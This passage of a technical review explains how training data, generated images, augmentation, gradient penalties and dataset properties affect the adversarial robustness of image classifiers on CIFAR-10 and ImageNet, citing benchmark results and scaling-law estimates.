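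A made-up example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are a million features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation 16. Weights taken from one image are nearly all noise, but the errors mostly cancel over a million features, and the classifier gets more than 99.9% of clean images right. An attacker can move every feature against its weight, so the noise in the weights adds to the attack instead of cancelling. If each feature can move by up to 0.25, the attack shifts the score by about 3.2 times its typical value, and nearly every image is misclassified. Averaging 20 images makes the weights less noisy, so the same attack shifts the score by only about three quarters of its typical value, and the classifier gets more than 99.9% of attacked images right.

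In this model, more images make an ordinary classifier robust without any change of objective, but they didn't do so for Carmon and colleagues' standard network. The difference probably arises because the model's noise is equal in every direction, which leaves no narrow, highly informative directions like those that Ilyas and colleagues identified as non-robust features. With real photographs, a standard network probably uses additional images to learn the fragile patterns more accurately. More data therefore seems to solve the shortage of images but not the separate problem of an objective that rewards fragile patterns.

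The number of extra images needed for robustness also depends on the kind of image. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every feature is +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can be robust after one training image, while a linear one still needs far more. The handwritten digits of MNIST are almost black and white, and adding a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels gave networks nearly the best robustness of the time at a budget of 0.1, even with standard training. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference.

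### Photographs and generated pictures

Later work replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models. The table gives leaderboard results for one large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The results come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (Gowal et al., 2020), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021), *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021), and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

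| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Source | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Photographs | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 1 million generated | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 88.5 | 64.2 |
| 100 million generated | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 50 million generated, newer model | *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 |

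All these networks used robust training, but the details varied between papers, so the images may not account for the whole gain. Taken at face value, generated pictures added between 7 and 14 points. Their quality mattered more than their number. Using 100 times as many pictures from the older kind of generator added about 2 points, and replacing those with half as many from a newer one added almost 5 more. A smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, showed the same pattern, scoring 60.7% with 1 million pictures, 63.4% with 100 million and 67.3% with 20 million from the newer generator. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100, where the larger network scored 30.0% without extra images, 36.9% with photographs and 42.7% with pictures from the newer generator.

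It is surprising that this works, because the generators learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images. Those 50,000 images must already contain much of the information needed for greater robustness. Adversarial training on them alone doesn't extract it, perhaps because a large network can memorize the attacked copies of 50,000 images but not those of 50 million.

### Augmentation and averaged parameters

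Carmon and colleagues tried two popular kinds of augmentation, AutoAugment and Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture. Both raised accuracy in standard training but added essentially nothing to adversarial training, where they should also have helped if a lack of variety were the problem.

Rebuffi and colleagues did get a benefit, mainly from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels accordingly. It depended on also averaging the network's parameters over the course of training:

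$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta$$

After each update, the averaged parameters $\bar\theta$ move slightly towards the current ones $\theta$. With $\tau=0.995$, a common setting, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates.

The explanation is the overfitting that Schmidt and colleagues observed. In adversarial training, robustness on new images typically peaks and then declines while robustness on the training images keeps rising. Augmentation slows this decline but doesn't raise the peak much, so comparing only the best single network from each run shows little benefit. Averaging benefits more because it works best over a long period in which the network changes but stays about equally robust, and augmentation provides that period. Without augmentation, the average soon includes parameters from the decline.

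The leaderboard can't show how much of the gain came from this, because Rebuffi and colleagues' 64.2% combines CutMix with generated pictures.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, estimates what would happen if this continued. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

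$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other letters are fitted constants. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on picture quality, which the researchers measured by how closely the statistics of the generated pictures match those of real ones. Making $N$ and $D$ larger shrinks the first two terms but leaves $E'$, so poor pictures limit robustness however many there are. Formulas fitted to some of the generators also predicted the loss for two generators left out of the fit.

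The fit suggests that the number of good images and the number of parameters should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the record network. The best network scored 73.7% after training on 300 million distinct generated images mixed with CIFAR-10's own. Another, trained on generated images alone, scored 71.7%.

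Even with unlimited perfect images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. That is at least a hundred million times the computation used for the best network. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong about the exact ceiling, but reaching it would be impractical even if it took far less computation. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* had already derived separate scaling laws to examine how much longer extra computing power could keep raising these scores.

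Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why accuracy might stop short of 100%. AutoAttack had caused their best network to misclassify 2,629 test images, and three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. They counted 727 as invalid because too few of the four could recognise the labelled object. Some of these images were merely unclear. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the object into a different one, such as a horse into a deer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

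Assuming people would have recognised all the other attacked images, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive but may be partly luck. The three people had worked on the project, and the attack targeted a particular network, not them. An attack on a more robust network might also produce more convincing wrong objects, which would lower the human figure.

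### The best results so far

The 73.7% from 2024 is still the highest CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists that network first. The 75.3% in Bunzel's comparison belongs to MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network after training. An attack adapted to that operation reduces MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below that of the original network, so the apparent gain came from making AutoAttack less effective.

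The best ImageNet model on the list that Croce and colleagues maintain has 59.7% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.6% clean accuracy. It comes from *MIMIR*, a paper first posted in December 2023. The next entry, from the same year, is 0.1 points behind. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 has 35.0% robust accuracy, so newer designs and training recipes have added almost 25 points.

### Penalising the gradient instead of attacking

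Adversarial training changes the objective, but it also gives the network attacked images, which are arguably new data. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, separated the two by training only on natural ImageNet pictures with this objective:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}\,L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda_{\mathrm{GN}}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_1$$

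The two $\lambda$s are weights, and $\sigma$ only corrects for the scale of the pixel values. The second term estimates how much an attacker could raise the loss. If the loss were linear near the image, the worst L-infinity attack would move every colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, and would raise the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

They started with a standard-trained Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, and trained it further. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with accuracy under AutoAttack in the three middle columns, and the time per batch of images.

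| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty gave 92% of the robustness of adversarial training for 63% of the computation. At the two smaller budgets it was almost as good, although the adversarial network might have done better if it had trained at those budgets. The gap would be expected to widen with the budget, because the penalty relies on a straight-line estimate that gets less accurate further from the image.

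A gradient penalty can make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust, so these results need more scrutiny than most. The evidence is fairly reassuring, because the scores come from AutoAttack and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the researchers raised the perturbation budget.

Earlier attempts at the same idea had done poorly on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced this to the activation function, the curve that a network applies to each number inside it. The usual choice, ReLU, has a sharp corner, so the gradient can be small at an image but change abruptly nearby. A ResNet-50 with ReLU couldn't learn the penalised objective properly and gained hardly any robustness. When they replaced ReLU with a smooth curve and kept the images and objective the same, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training on the same network, so robustness also depended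 on the architecture.

They also report a significant gain in robustness from pushing the gradient to concentrate on edges in the image, without penalising its size. This suggests that natural-looking gradients can contribute to robustness and are not only a side effect of adversarial training, though an objective that changes where the gradient concentrates may also shrink it.

### Standard training as a first phase

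The network in the gradient-penalty experiment had already learned its features through standard training. The method in *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts with standard training, then switches to adversarial training on the same images after a number of passes through the data. The paper reports similar or better robustness, higher clean accuracy and 8% to 25% less training computation.

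Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that an update with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Replacing a fifth of the adversarial passes with ordinary passes would therefore cut the total by about 18%, which accounts for the saving.

It is less clear why robustness doesn't suffer. Wang and colleagues give a bound on the final error that gets tighter when the training distribution shifts less from round to round. They suggest that the first phase produces features that reduce this shift, but they assume this instead of deriving it. A more specific reason comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's theoretical model, in which adversarial training mostly cleans up features that standard training has already learned. If so, the standard objective can learn those features with less compute, but it can't clean them up.

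### Images with the same meaning and different robustness

All the experiments above leave the images looking roughly the same. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), Ding, Lui and colleagues kept the training objective fixed and altered the whole dataset, both training and test images, in ways that preserve what each image shows.

One experiment increased the saturation of CIFAR-10 images by pushing colour values towards 0 or 1, as Zhang and Zhu did in their test of texture. Networks with standard training stayed almost as accurate as before up to a saturation level of 16, where the images look very strange. For adversarially trained networks, however, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Reducing the saturation below that of the original images lowered their robust accuracy to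 33.0%.

Smoothing the MNIST digits, the reverse change, creates more grey pixels. It left standard training unaffected but made adversarial training much less effective. Even brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure might, changed how robust adversarial training made the classifier.

Schmidt and colleagues' binary model predicts this pattern, because a network can round off small changes to pixels that are nearly 0 or 1. But saturating photographs before classifying them wouldn't be a defence. Ding and colleagues' attacker changes the picture after saturation, when its values are already far apart, and an attack on the original photograph would be much easier. By Zhang and Zhu's formula with $p=16$, saturation turns a nearly grey value of 0.51 into 0.81, but if the attacker first lowers that value by 8/255, saturation turns it into 0.16.

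The score is therefore high mostly because the same budget is smaller relative to the differences between pictures. Ding and colleagues used only a ten-step PGD attack, so the exact figures may be too high, but that alone is unlikely to explain a change of 36 points. A robustness score depends on the dataset as well as the training method, so comparing scores across datasets gives little evidence about which method is better.

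### How far one can replace the other

The benefit of the images depends on the objective, because Carmon and colleagues' extra images helped only under an objective that discouraged the network from using fragile patterns. With more data, standard training might eventually produce some robustness, but the available evidence suggests this would be extremely slow. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by only about 3.2% on average, compared with 13.4% for a model ten times as large. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. The attacks had no access to the models' gradients, so they were easier to withstand than AutoAttack.

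Images optimised for standard training do better than a random collection of the same size, but only when the collection is small. Changing the training objective, as the gradient penalty does, is a much better substitute for adversarial training and needs no new images. It reduces computation only moderately, and one run of 100 passes through ImageNet still takes about a week on eight graphics processors. Computation is a bigger problem at larger scales. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies the need to compute attacks throughout training as the main obstacle to using larger models and datasets.

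Changing the training images can replace a robust objective only to a small extent, though even with a robust objective, too little data still limits the result. Existing images that show robust features clearly are probably most useful as extra data for adversarial training, where fewer images that closely resemble real photographs seem to help more than a larger number of poorer ones.
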